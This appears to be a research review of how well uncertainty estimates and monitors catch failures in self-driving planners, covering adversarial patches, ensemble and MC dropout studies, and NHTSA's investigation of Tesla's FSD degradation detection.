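The four planners in *Off the Rails* score a set of candidate trajectories and follow the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive refines a small set of typical trajectories before scoring them, while the GTRS planners score between 4,096 and 16,384 candidates. GTRS-DP scores them by how closely they resemble expert driving. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also predict whether each trajectory would lead to a collision or leave the road. None of the four applies a separate rule-based check to the chosen trajectory.

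The scores of a safe and an unsafe trajectory are often close. If a change to the image can move any score by at most $d$, it can reverse the ranking of two trajectories only if their scores differ by less than $2d$. Bouzidi and colleagues present a similar condition as sufficient for a switch, but scores may not move as far as the limit allows. A larger set of candidate trajectories is likely to include more unsafe ones with scores close to the best.

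The researchers inserted patches digitally into recorded NAVSIM images, on the vehicles around the car. For comparison, they also inserted random patterns:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random pattern | Collisions, adversarial patch | Driving score, no patch | Driving score, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
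| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The patches had little effect on GTRS-DP, though it collided far more often than the other three planners even without them. But it was not robust in general. The researchers also tested an attack that requires access to the car's camera feed and makes barely visible changes across the whole front camera image. Under this attack, GTRS-DP's collision rate rose from 11.3% to 50.7% and its score fell from 0.78 to 0.16, the largest drop of the four. The other three had collision rates between 25.8% and 45.0%.

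The patch results may overstate the danger because the researchers gave the attacker full access to each planner and tested each patch on scenes from the one recorded drive they had designed it for. NAVSIM also scores a single four-second plan, so the results don't show whether a car would recover as its view changed. According to *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, there has been very little closed-loop research on such attacks.

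### When the faulty score is also the confidence

In this kind of planner, the scores determine both the path and, in some proposals, the uncertainty estimate. An attack that corrupts the scores therefore affects both. The measure that Sima and colleagues use, for example, is the entropy of the scores across their five driving directions:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is direction $k$'s share of the total score. $H$ is zero if one direction has the whole score and about 1.6 if all five have equal shares. Sima and colleagues treat a value above 0.8 as a sign of possible failure.

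Suppose that the road goes straight on and a patch makes the planner favour a slight left turn. In this invented example, the car takes the direction with the largest share:

| | Forward | Slight left | Each other direction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Patch with a moderate effect | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Patch with a strong effect | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

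A stronger attack can be harder to detect than a weaker one. The moderate effect changes the car's direction, but it also raises the entropy above 0.8 and triggers an alarm. The strong effect produces the same entropy as normal driving, because entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread, not whether the right direction has the highest score.

Some collisions might not change this measure. The patches in *Off the Rails* mainly caused frontal collisions, and the planners left the road about as rarely as without them. If a patch makes the planner drive on instead of braking behind another vehicle, most of the score may stay in the "forward" group. Bouzidi and colleagues did not report any uncertainty estimate, so it is unknown whether an alarm would have sounded in their tests.

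Learned predictions of danger have a similar weakness. GTRS-Aug predicts collisions explicitly, yet the patches more than tripled its collision rate. Its collision predictions depend on the same image features as its other scores, so a patch that distorts these features can lead it to score an unsafe trajectory as safe.

Sima and colleagues use their measure mainly to adjust the planner while it drives, changing its scoring part to reduce entropy. This improved driving on ordinary NAVSIM scenes, but under attack it might make the planner more certain of the wrong direction. They also show a scene with no attacker in which the planner was so confident in a poor trajectory that the adjustment did not change its choice.

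### Physical tests

To work on real roads, a patch has to mislead the network despite changing light, imperfect printing and a moving camera. Sato and colleagues tested printed patches on a miniature road under 12 lighting conditions, and the patches still misled the lane-detection network. They also drove a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot towards cardboard boxes beside the lane. For safety, they fed the car's software the lane detector's false output from an earlier simulation instead of putting a patch on the road.

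The car hit the boxes in all ten runs. Its lane departure warning never sounded, because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The factory-installed forward collision warning sounded in five runs, but on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. In simulation, the patches made cars leave their lane in less than a second on average, while drivers take about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. An uncertainty alarm would therefore have to sound before the car began to drift, or trigger an automatic response.

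*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a less conspicuous attack on end-to-end driving models. A vehicle in front displayed patterns that led the attacked car to a different destination while the attacked car kept driving normally. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes in CARLA. The physical test used a small model car, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on a full-size one. If the car drives this smoothly, a trigger based on sudden changes in the plan would probably have little to detect.

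Tests on commercial cars give some reason to doubt that such attacks work well outside the laboratory. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested existing methods for hiding road signs on four popular car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested transfer between academic models.

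One likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a patch has to hide the sign the whole time. A patch with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each of 20 independent moments hides it at all 20 only 12% of the time. But this protection is specific to signs, and a planner that computes a new path from each frame may not have it.

### What a rise in uncertainty is worth

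Early studies suggested that uncertainty might reveal attacks in general. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian neural networks became uncertain when given altered images. Later work pointed out that its attacks were weak.

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for image classifiers, an attacker who takes the monitor into account can keep its uncertainty reading low. Even attacks that aimed only to cause a wrong answer defeated the monitor in most of the paper's tests. Each network received equal numbers of normal and altered images and rejected those with the highest uncertainty. Its score was its accuracy on the rest, averaged over many rejection rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5% and random rejection 50%. With MC dropout on small colour photographs, the score was 77% under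 a weak attack but only 23% under a stronger one. Under the stronger attack, the altered images had lower uncertainty than the normal ones, so the network rejected normal images and kept altered ones. This resembles the third row of the entropy example.

These attacks changed whole images digitally, which is easier than fooling a moving car with a printed patch. The most thorough Bayesian method in the study also did better, with 63% on handwritten digits under the stronger attack. So the study does not show how often a road patch would leave a driving policy's uncertainty low.

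The patches in the OpenPilot study were designed to bend the detected lane, not to keep the confidence score high. The drop in confidence is evidence that a monitor can catch such patches, and a car should respond to it, but it does not guarantee that the monitor would catch other patches. Developers can test on a representative sample of roads to estimate how often a monitor misses accidental failures. They cannot rely in the same way on a detection rate measured on one set of patches, because an attacker who learns how the monitor works can choose a different patch.

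## How many driving failures uncertainty estimates catch

Accidental failures are easier to study than attacks, because researchers can let a policy drive until it fails and check whether an alarm came first. Grewal and colleagues got the best result in such tests with an ensemble of ten networks, which raised an alarm three seconds before 88% of failures. Other researchers predicted a smaller share of failures, partly because they used weaker uncertainty measures and partly because their policies failed for other reasons.

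### Ensembles in bad weather and with faulty networks

Grewal and colleagues worked with DAVE-2, a network from NVIDIA that turns a single camera image into a steering angle. In the Udacity simulator, which has closed tracks, its only task is to keep a car on the road at a constant 30 miles per hour. A failure is any moment when the car leaves the track. The test covered 265 failures from three sets of recorded drives:

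- **Extreme weather.** DAVE-2 had trained only in sunshine and now drove at night or in rain, snow or fog, sometimes with darkness and bad weather combined.
- **Moderate weather.** The rain, fog or snow was milder, and the light changed little.
- **Faulty networks.** The weather was sunny, but the network at the wheel came from a training run with a deliberate mistake in it, and it occasionally left the road.

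To score these drives, the researchers trained new copies of DAVE-2 on more than 32,000 images from sunny drives and combined them into ensembles. They summarised recall $R$ and precision $P$ in an $F_3$ score, which gives recall more weight:

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R}$$

Ensembles of 5, 10 and 50 networks reached average scores of 90, 92 and 94 out of 100. The best versions of MC dropout reached 73 to 76. They also warned of most failures, but only about 36% of their alarms were correct, against 78% to 96% for the ensembles. For the ensemble of ten, recall depended on how early the warning had to come:

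| | Recall, 1 second before | Recall, 2 seconds before | Recall, 3 seconds before | Precision, 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Moderate weather | 100% | 98% | 79% | 89% |
| Faulty networks | 100% | 97% | 87% | 100% |
| Average | 100% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The results for the faulty networks are the most encouraging, because the weather in those drives was the same as in training. The researchers also tested SelfOracle, a detector that measures only how unusual an image looks. On average over the three warning times, it caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those by faulty networks. The ensemble of ten caught 95% of the failures by faulty networks. Disagreement between steering networks therefore seems to contain information that a measure of how unusual the image looks does not.

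The $F_3$ score penalizes false alarms only lightly. In extreme weather, the ensemble of ten scored 87 even though more than half of its alarms were false. The researchers also report each method at the alarm threshold that worked best on the test drives. This somewhat inflates every method's score, although the ensembles did well at every threshold tested.

Perfect recall one second before a failure is less useful than it sounds, because at 30 miles per hour the car is then about 13 metres from leaving the track and its view of the road may already be unusual. Three seconds before a failure is a more practical test, and the results at that point were better in extreme weather than in moderate weather. In moderate weather, the ensemble of ten missed 21% of the failures, and the ensembles of five and fifty each missed 30%. If the missed failures came from errors that all the members shared,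 adding members would probably make little difference, but the causes of these misses are unknown.

### Who was driving when the alarm sounded

The networks that produced the uncertainty estimate almost certainly did not have the same fault as the network that was driving, so the result for the faulty networks is not good evidence for self-assessment. The recorded drives came from an earlier dataset. Grewal and colleagues trained their ensembles afterwards, on ordinary sunny data, and kept only networks that could drive several laps without a mistake. They do not describe the ensembles as independent monitors, but the set-up implies that they were, because sound networks were estimating uncertainty on images from a car that a faulty network was steering.

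Suppose the faulty network steers slightly too far right in every left-hand bend. The car drifts towards the edge of the road, the sound networks receive a view that was rare in their training data, and their steering angles diverge. This divergence is a useful warning, but it does not depend on the faulty network's own uncertainty estimate. Five networks with the same fault might have agreed on the wrong angle all the way to the edge, or they might have disagreed once the car got there, since the view would have been unusual for them too. The experiment cannot show which would have happened.

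The 87% is therefore evidence for adding a separately trained monitor. The weather results are closer to a test of self-assessment. The ensembles were not driving in those runs either, but, like the driving network, they had not seen rain or snow in training. To test self-assessment with a training fault, researchers would have to train every ensemble member with the fault and then let the ensemble drive.

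### Failures among the most confident drives

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. Their policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users and the shape of the road instead of camera images, so it is not fully end-to-end. It learned by self-play, with up to 32 copies driving in the same simulated scene and improving by trial and error. Half of the copies also earned a reward for making their neighbours more uncertain, so that the others would practise in difficult situations.

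The researchers measured uncertainty with five passes of MC dropout. They added together how much the passes disagreed about the next action and how much the policy's estimates of how well the drive would go varied between passes. They then sorted about 113,000 agent episodes, each one road user's drive through one scene, into ten equal groups by uncertainty. A drive counted as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

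The relationship is strong, but each group contains about 11,300 drives, so even the least uncertain group has roughly 114 failures, compared with about 1,690 in the most uncertain group.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many failures an alarm would miss. Over all drives, 2.25% of vehicles collided, 1.13% left the road and 0.20% did not finish, so at most about 3.6% failed, or some 4,000 drives. The most uncertain group therefore had at least 42% of all failures. The other nine groups each had at least 114 failures, or more than 1,000 in total. An alarm that sounded only in the most uncertain tenth of drives would have missed between 38% and 58% of the failures. These limits are approximate because the separate rates are averages over four trained policies. The comparison also covers whole drives, so it does not show how early an alarm would have sounded.

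Marvi and colleagues also converted the uncertainty into a probability of failure and found that it was well calibrated. Across groups of drives with similar predicted probabilities, the predicted and actual failure rates differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points (an expected calibration error of 0.014).

Confident failures can occur even when uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. If the model gives every drive in the least uncertain group a 1% chance of failure, and 114 of the 11,300 drives fail, the prediction is almost exactly right for the group but can't be used to identify which drives will fail.

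An average can also hide failures concentrated in one situation. Suppose 100 of the 114 failures happen at one kind of junction, which appears in only 200 of the drives. The vehicle fails in half of those drives, while the model predicts a 1% chance of failure. In the other 11,100 drives it fails 14 times, or 0.13% of the time. The calibration error does not reveal the problem, because the group as a whole still fails at the predicted rate of 1%. A shortcut cue could produce this pattern, because the policy would fail only where the cue was misleading.

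The training scheme has a related limitation because a copy earns its extra reward when a neighbour becomes more uncertain, not when the neighbour makes a mistake. The copy has no incentive to look for situations in which its neighbour is wrong but still certain, so the training probably does less to reduce confident failures than other failures.

### Results in familiar conditions

Michelmore and colleagues used the same simulator as the DAVE-2 study, and a similar network, but without changing the weather. One version of their network outputs a single steering angle. Another chooses among 200 small ranges of angles and gives each a probability, which makes it possible to calculate the mutual information:

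$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the set of probabilities from dropout pass $m$, $\bar{p}$ is their average over all $M$ passes, and $H$ is the entropy. Mutual information is high when the passes put high probability on different angles. It is zero when they all give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are concentrated on a wrong angle.

The researchers took 200 random test images and judged by eye whether the network's steering angle would keep the car on the road for about three seconds. They then compared the uncertainty for safe and unsafe angles using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe angle has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The variance of the single steering angle had an AUC of only 0.64, and mutual information had an AUC of 0.77. With a threshold chosen to miss few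 unsafe angles, mutual information caught 81% of them but also flagged 28% of the safe ones.

They also let the network drive until it crashed. Three seconds before a crash, mutual information was above the threshold in 73% of cases, again with a false-alarm rate of 28%. In the first five crashes, it first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds ahead. Some of these early warnings could be false alarms, because mutual information was also above the threshold in 28% of normal moments. If each second were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in seven seconds would be about 90%.

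Familiar weather may explain why these figures are much weaker than those for the ensembles of DAVE-2 networks, but there are other possible reasons. MC dropout also did worse than ensembles in the later study, and the networks here drove jerkily, at about 15 miles per hour. The version with a single steering angle crashed about twice per lap.

Sima and colleagues counted confident failures more directly, using a planner that scores thousands of trajectories. They tested it on NAVSIM, where the test scenes come from the same collection of real drives as the training scenes, and defined a failure as a plan that scored zero. The entropy over the five driving directions was above its threshold in 62.8% of the failures, so an alarm based on entropy would have missed the other 37.2%. Entropy was the best of the four uncertainty measures they tried, and the worst caught only 41.3% of the failures.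 Since NAVSIM scores single plans, these figures describe bad plans rather than crashes.

Uncertainty estimates are also not always more useful in unfamiliar surroundings. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a component that predicts whether another road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. They trained five networks on recordings from a junction in China, then tested them there and at junctions in Bulgaria and the United States. The total uncertainty in the table is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, which includes both doubt about what the road user will do and disagreement between the networks. The researchers measured this disagreement by mutual information.

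| Junction | Average total uncertainty | Average disagreement | AUC of disagreement for detecting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China (training site) | 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.864 |
| Bulgaria | 0.299 | 0.100 | 0.863 |
| United States | 0.429 | 0.148 | 0.752 |

In Bulgaria, the predictions were less accurate than at the training site. Disagreement was higher there, as it should be, but total uncertainty was lower. At the American junction, both measures rose, but disagreement became worse at distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones. An alarm based on disagreement would go off more often in such a place, but each alarm would be less informative.

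How well uncertainty ranked errors also depended on the type of model. Shao and colleagues tested two other models that predict where road users will move, and measured how much sorting by uncertainty closed the gap between a random order and a perfect one. It closed 68% to 92% of the gap for ensembles of Trajectron++, depending on the error measure, but only 23% to 39% for ensembles of PGP, which had achieved some of the best results on a standard benchmark. The researchers suggest that PGP's random sampling and its grouping of similar trajectories make the spread of its outputs less informative.

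### What planners do when the estimate is low and wrong

Some recent planners use their uncertainty estimate to change how they drive instead of alerting a human.

EnDfuser, the planner by Wintel and colleagues, stops the car when its candidate trajectories differ too much in speed. This simple rule raised its driving score on a closed-loop benchmark by 1.7%. When the candidates agree, the car follows its plan, as it did in the right-turn collision, where variance did not rise.

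Centaur, a method by Sima and colleagues, changes the planner itself before each plan by taking one small training step that would have reduced the entropy in the previous four frames. This can help because the planner follows the single trajectory with the highest score, which may be an outlier. At one roundabout, the planner picked a slight left turn into oncoming traffic, although most other slight-left trajectories had low scores. The training step reduced the weight of that direction, and the planner turned right instead.

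The step raised the overall NAVSIM score from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. On 229 especially difficult scenes, it raised the score from 56.5 to 74.1. But the step makes the policy more certain of whichever direction is already ahead, even a wrong one. In the 11 difficult scenes that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3, though that sample is too small to establish a pattern.

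An alarm in such a car should use the entropy measured before the training step. Because the step is designed to lower entropy, a low value afterwards is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

Filos and colleagues' ensemble planner has a similar problem. If every member rates the same dangerous trajectory highly, the planner will choose it without requesting help.

*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) estimates uncertainty at an earlier stage. It predicts the positions of lane markings and other road users, each with a scale $b$ for how far off the position may be. The planner receives these scales as input. They also control a gate that sets how much weight the planner gives to past information, such as the car's recent speed. On a demanding version of NAVSIM, the score rose from 25.9 to 28.7. Most of the gain came from the gate; without it, the score was 26.7. The improvement was in artificially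 generated scenes, where rendering errors can confuse the detector. On the original scenes, the score fell slightly.

The scale $b$ is a learned estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and Gao and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. Like other learned noise estimates, $b$ can stay small when the detector relies on a shortcut cue. The system estimates $b$ only for objects it detects, so a missed pedestrian has no $b$. The gate may make such a miss worse. In an example of a simple scene, it prioritized the car's own forward speed and acceleration. A scene with an undetected pedestrian would look simpler than it is, so the planner might rely more on the car's current speed. Li and colleagues found that this cue could nearly replace the cameras in open-loop tests.

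### Errors weighted by uncertainty

Uncertainty can also help developers decide which policy to put on the road. Testing every version in closed loop is expensive, and the average error on recorded drives is a poor guide to how well a policy will drive. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, propose to multiply each error by the uncertainty at that moment:

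$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the policy's error on recorded frame $i$, $u_i$ is the variance from MC dropout, and $\gamma$ sets how much the variance counts. The full metric is a weighted sum of several such scores. Across 82 versions of TransFuser in CARLA, it correlated with the closed-loop driving score at 0.69, 0.08 higher than earlier offline metrics. With an ensemble in place of dropout, the correlation rose to 0.80. On longer routes with a model car, however, the error alone predicted the driving score better.

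This is evidence that uncertain moments matter for driving quality, but it is weaker evidence that a policy's uncertainty identifies that policy's own mistakes. When Aich and colleagues weighted the errors of all the other models by the variances from one fixed model, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which model supplied the variances. The variance therefore seems mainly to identify scenes that are difficult for all the models.

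The formula also gives little weight to confident errors. With $\gamma = 1$, an error of 8° with a variance of 0.02 contributes 0.16 to the sum, while an error of 1° with a variance of 4 contributes 4, 25 times as much. An error with zero variance contributes nothing. A developer who selected policies by this metric alone could choose one that makes the same mistakes with more confidence.

### How the choice of test affects the answer

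The share of failures that an estimate catches is an average over the kinds of failure in the test. If $w_c$ is the share of failures with cause $c$, and $r_c$ is the recall for that cause, then

$$\text{recall} = \sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

Suppose an alarm catches 95% of failures caused by bad weather but only 10% of those caused by a shortcut cue. If a test has 95 failures from weather and 5 from the shortcut, the alarm's recall is about 91%. If the test has 50 of each, the same alarm's recall is about 53%.

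Weather is a favourable case for uncertainty estimates because rain or darkness changes the whole image, which tends to make the networks' outputs diverge. In a shortcut failure, however, the image may look almost exactly like the training data. The drives that Grewal and colleagues used included no failures that researchers had produced with a shortcut cue. Some of the failures in Marvi and colleagues' simulations and in NAVSIM may be shortcut failures, but the published recall figures and failure rates do not separate failures by cause.

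A test's design can also rule out some failures. The DAVE-2 car drives at constant speed, so it cannot get stuck at a green light. Even if it got stuck, it would still be on the track, so this would not count as a failure.

To measure confident failures, researchers would need to produce each kind deliberately:

| Cause | How to produce the failures |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Drive in weather or places that are missing from the training data |
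| Causal confusion | Let the car wait at a red light, and count a failure if it has not moved some seconds after the change to green |
| Shortcut cue | Change one detail of a familiar route, such as removing the cones from roadworks |
| Training fault | Train every ensemble member on the same flawed data, and let the ensemble drive |
| Adversarial patch | Design the patch to change the plan and also keep the uncertainty low |

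For each cause, the researchers would have to report the number of failures and the share in which the uncertainty estimate stayed below the threshold until it was too late to act. They would need to fix the threshold before the test and report how often it causes false alarms in ordinary driving. They should also state whether the estimate came from the driving policy itself or from separate networks.

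Estimating how often an alarm misses failures from each cause requires enough failures from that cause. If an alarm catches 20 out of 20 shortcut failures, it could still miss up to 14% of such failures in general, at the 95% confidence level. If it catches 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to 3%.

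## Tesla's degradation detection and the US federal investigation

The studies that measured how many failures an alarm catches used simulators or recorded drives. The best-documented case on public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human supervises. FSD includes a monitor called degradation detection, which is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the car's cameras and alert the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated FSD crashes in such conditions since October 2024, and its investigation now focuses on whether the monitor works.

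### Why the cars have a monitor

FSD uses only cameras to detect the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, and projects a path from what it detects. Until 2021, Tesla's cars also used radar. Tesla developed degradation detection when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and sent the feature to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

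The investigation concerns visibility conditions that the car cannot correct by itself. Ordinary rain and darkness generally don't count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Glare from a low sun may count if adjusting the camera's exposure doesn't fix it, and so may fog or airborne dust. Degradation detection is meant to prompt the driver to take over in such conditions.

### From four crashes to nine

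NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of glare, fog or dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the alleged defect as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. That wording covers poor driving as well as missing alerts.

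On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article in the trade publication Electrek, describes this as the last step before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall. The step typically takes up to 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, including the fatal one.

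The alleged defect has narrowed to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. A camera-based car will have trouble in thick fog whatever its developers do, so safety depends heavily on whether the car detects the fog and hands control to the driver.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA describes these conditions as common. It has not published the alerts' lead times in seconds, so they cannot be compared with the one to three seconds that Grewal and colleagues tested in their simulator.

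Tesla's answers to the regulator included further crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor again either failed to detect degraded visibility or alerted the driver too late to react. NHTSA found that in each of these crashes FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Perception and the monitor therefore failed in the same drives, plausibly because both depend on the same cameras. If glare hides the car ahead, the software may process the image as an empty road, and a confidence score computed only for detected objects would not reflect the missed car. A monitor that measures the quality of the whole image could still detect the glare. NHTSA has not explained which kind Tesla uses.

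Tesla has since changed the monitor. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update, if installed at the time, may have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The summary that opened the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), shows that NHTSA's concern extends to the updated version. When NHTSA wrote the summary, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

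In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates degradation from glare. If so, the monitor would have less to detect in bright sun. The technique would probably help less with fog and dust, which block light from the road before it reaches the camera.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

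### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, the regulator sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. Much of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concerns timing. For each condition in which the system hands control to the driver, NHTSA wants to know:

- how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it first comes into view, and whether it does so with confidence scores, by monitoring the sensors or in some other way
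- how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged
- how much time passes between detection and an alert to the driver
- how much time passes between the alert and the moment the system disengages
- whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before that moment.

These intervals matter because the delays add up. If the car will reach an obstacle $t_{\text{hazard}}$ seconds after the fog comes into view, the driver has

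$$t_{\text{driver}} = t_{\text{hazard}} - t_{\text{recognise}} - t_{\text{alert}}$$

seconds left when the alert appears. Suppose that a car at 70 miles per hour is six seconds from a stationary vehicle when the fog comes into view. If the system needs three seconds to recognise the fog and one more to issue the alert, the driver has two seconds. Drivers take about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, by the figure that Sato and colleagues used, and the car then still has to brake. The monitor in this invented example is right about the fog, but the car crashes anyway.

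NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla could not answer this from its cars' recorded alerts alone, because a condition the system never recognises produces no alert. It would have to compare those records with other evidence of the visibility, such as a person's judgement of the video.

Several requests concern how the monitor decides when to issue an alert. In the first weeks of the investigation, NHTSA asked what triggers each alert and how the alert manages the confidence that the system conveys (*Information Request ID PE24031-01*, 2024). In the July letter, it asked more specifically for the "decision threshold on the confidence value that triggers the alert". This suggests that NHTSA believes some kind of score has to cross a threshold, but it doesn't show that Tesla uses such a score or, if it does, how it calculates it.

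In its letter, NHTSA names two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it asks for the size of the training and test datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. These questions would make most sense if the components were classifiers, meaning networks trained on labelled examples to tell poor visibility from good. Such a classifier learns what poor visibility looks like and doesn't measure disagreement between driving networks. It could miss a form of glare that was rare in its training data.

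NHTSA also asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility, or the needless braking they cause, and whether the update changed the number of missed detections. Tesla has good reason to avoid false alarms, because a monitor that made the car brake whenever the sun was low would annoy drivers and could be dangerous. But if Tesla did so by raising a threshold, some real cases of impaired vision would no longer trigger an alert. Whether this happened is not public.

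Even a correct and timely alert can fail if the driver overlooks it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any tests of how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to take over. The agency does not link the change to any particular crash in its letter.

### What a missing alert can and cannot show

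To a driver, a missing alert is the same whatever caused it. For the question of confident failures, the cause matters, and at least four explanations would fit NHTSA's description of the crashes:

| Possible explanation | Is it a confident failure? | What NHTSA has requested that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's score stayed at its normal level | Yes, if the score is the policy's own uncertainty estimate | Number of missed detections, and how the system identifies poor visibility |
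| The score rose, but not as far as the threshold | Yes, on the same condition, though a lower threshold might have caught it | The threshold, and any changes to it |
| The score crossed the threshold too late | Only until the alarm | The intervals between obscurity, recognition and alert |
| The system detected the problem but did not show the driver an alert | No | Alerts in each crash, including those that drivers cannot see |

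NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes belong in each row. There is no public sign that Tesla uses a deep ensemble, MC dropout or another Bayesian method, so the crashes are not evidence that the members of an ensemble predicted the same wrong path. It is also unclear how many of the cars had an end-to-end policy, because the investigation covers every version of FSD and NHTSA's summaries describe the system's inputs and projected path but not how Tesla trained it.

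The crashes can be reconciled with the simulator results, in which uncertainty estimates worked relatively well in bad weather. Even in the simulator, Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of ten raised more false alarms in extreme weather than a company could easily accept across millions of cars, and it missed some failures in milder weather. Glare may also be harder to detect than a simulated snowstorm, because it can hide one part of an image, perhaps the part with the car ahead, and leave the rest looking normal.

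We also can't calculate the monitor's recall from these crashes. NHTSA started from reported crashes, so it counted cases in which the monitor failed and left out any driver who saw a timely alert, took over and drove on safely. With nine crashes, the monitor's recall would be 10% if there was one such driver and 91% if there were 91. Tesla may have the data to narrow this down, and NHTSA has asked for some of it, including the miles Tesla's cars drove each month with FSD on.

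### Tesla's answers

The July letter gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked on 5 August for more time on some of the questions, and the agency agreed the next day. The other answers were still due on 12 August. No public version of those answers has been found, and as far as the published documents show, the investigation remains open.

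Tesla's earlier answers to NHTSA are mostly secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. In *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla made the same kind of request for data on 22 reported incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one set of answers has no public version because Tesla's request covered the whole response.

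In its *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), NHTSA asked how Tesla's robotaxis would stay safe in glare, fog, dust, rain or snow, and whether it would matter if the bad visibility began during a ride. This is a harder problem than for FSD because a driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so the monitor would have to start a safe manoeuvre or call for remote help. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla also told NHTSA all these answers were confidential.

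In public, Tesla has mostly described what FSD can do. In its July letter, NHTSA lists 15 statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

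Musk has defended Tesla's decision to use cameras alone. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he argued that cameras had become so good that adding ordinary radar would make the car less safe, though he conceded that high-resolution radar would help. The document in the headline is an internal paper that Tesla gave to NHTSA, which considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras in these crashes. Electrek infers from the paper's title that it favours radar, but its contents are not public.

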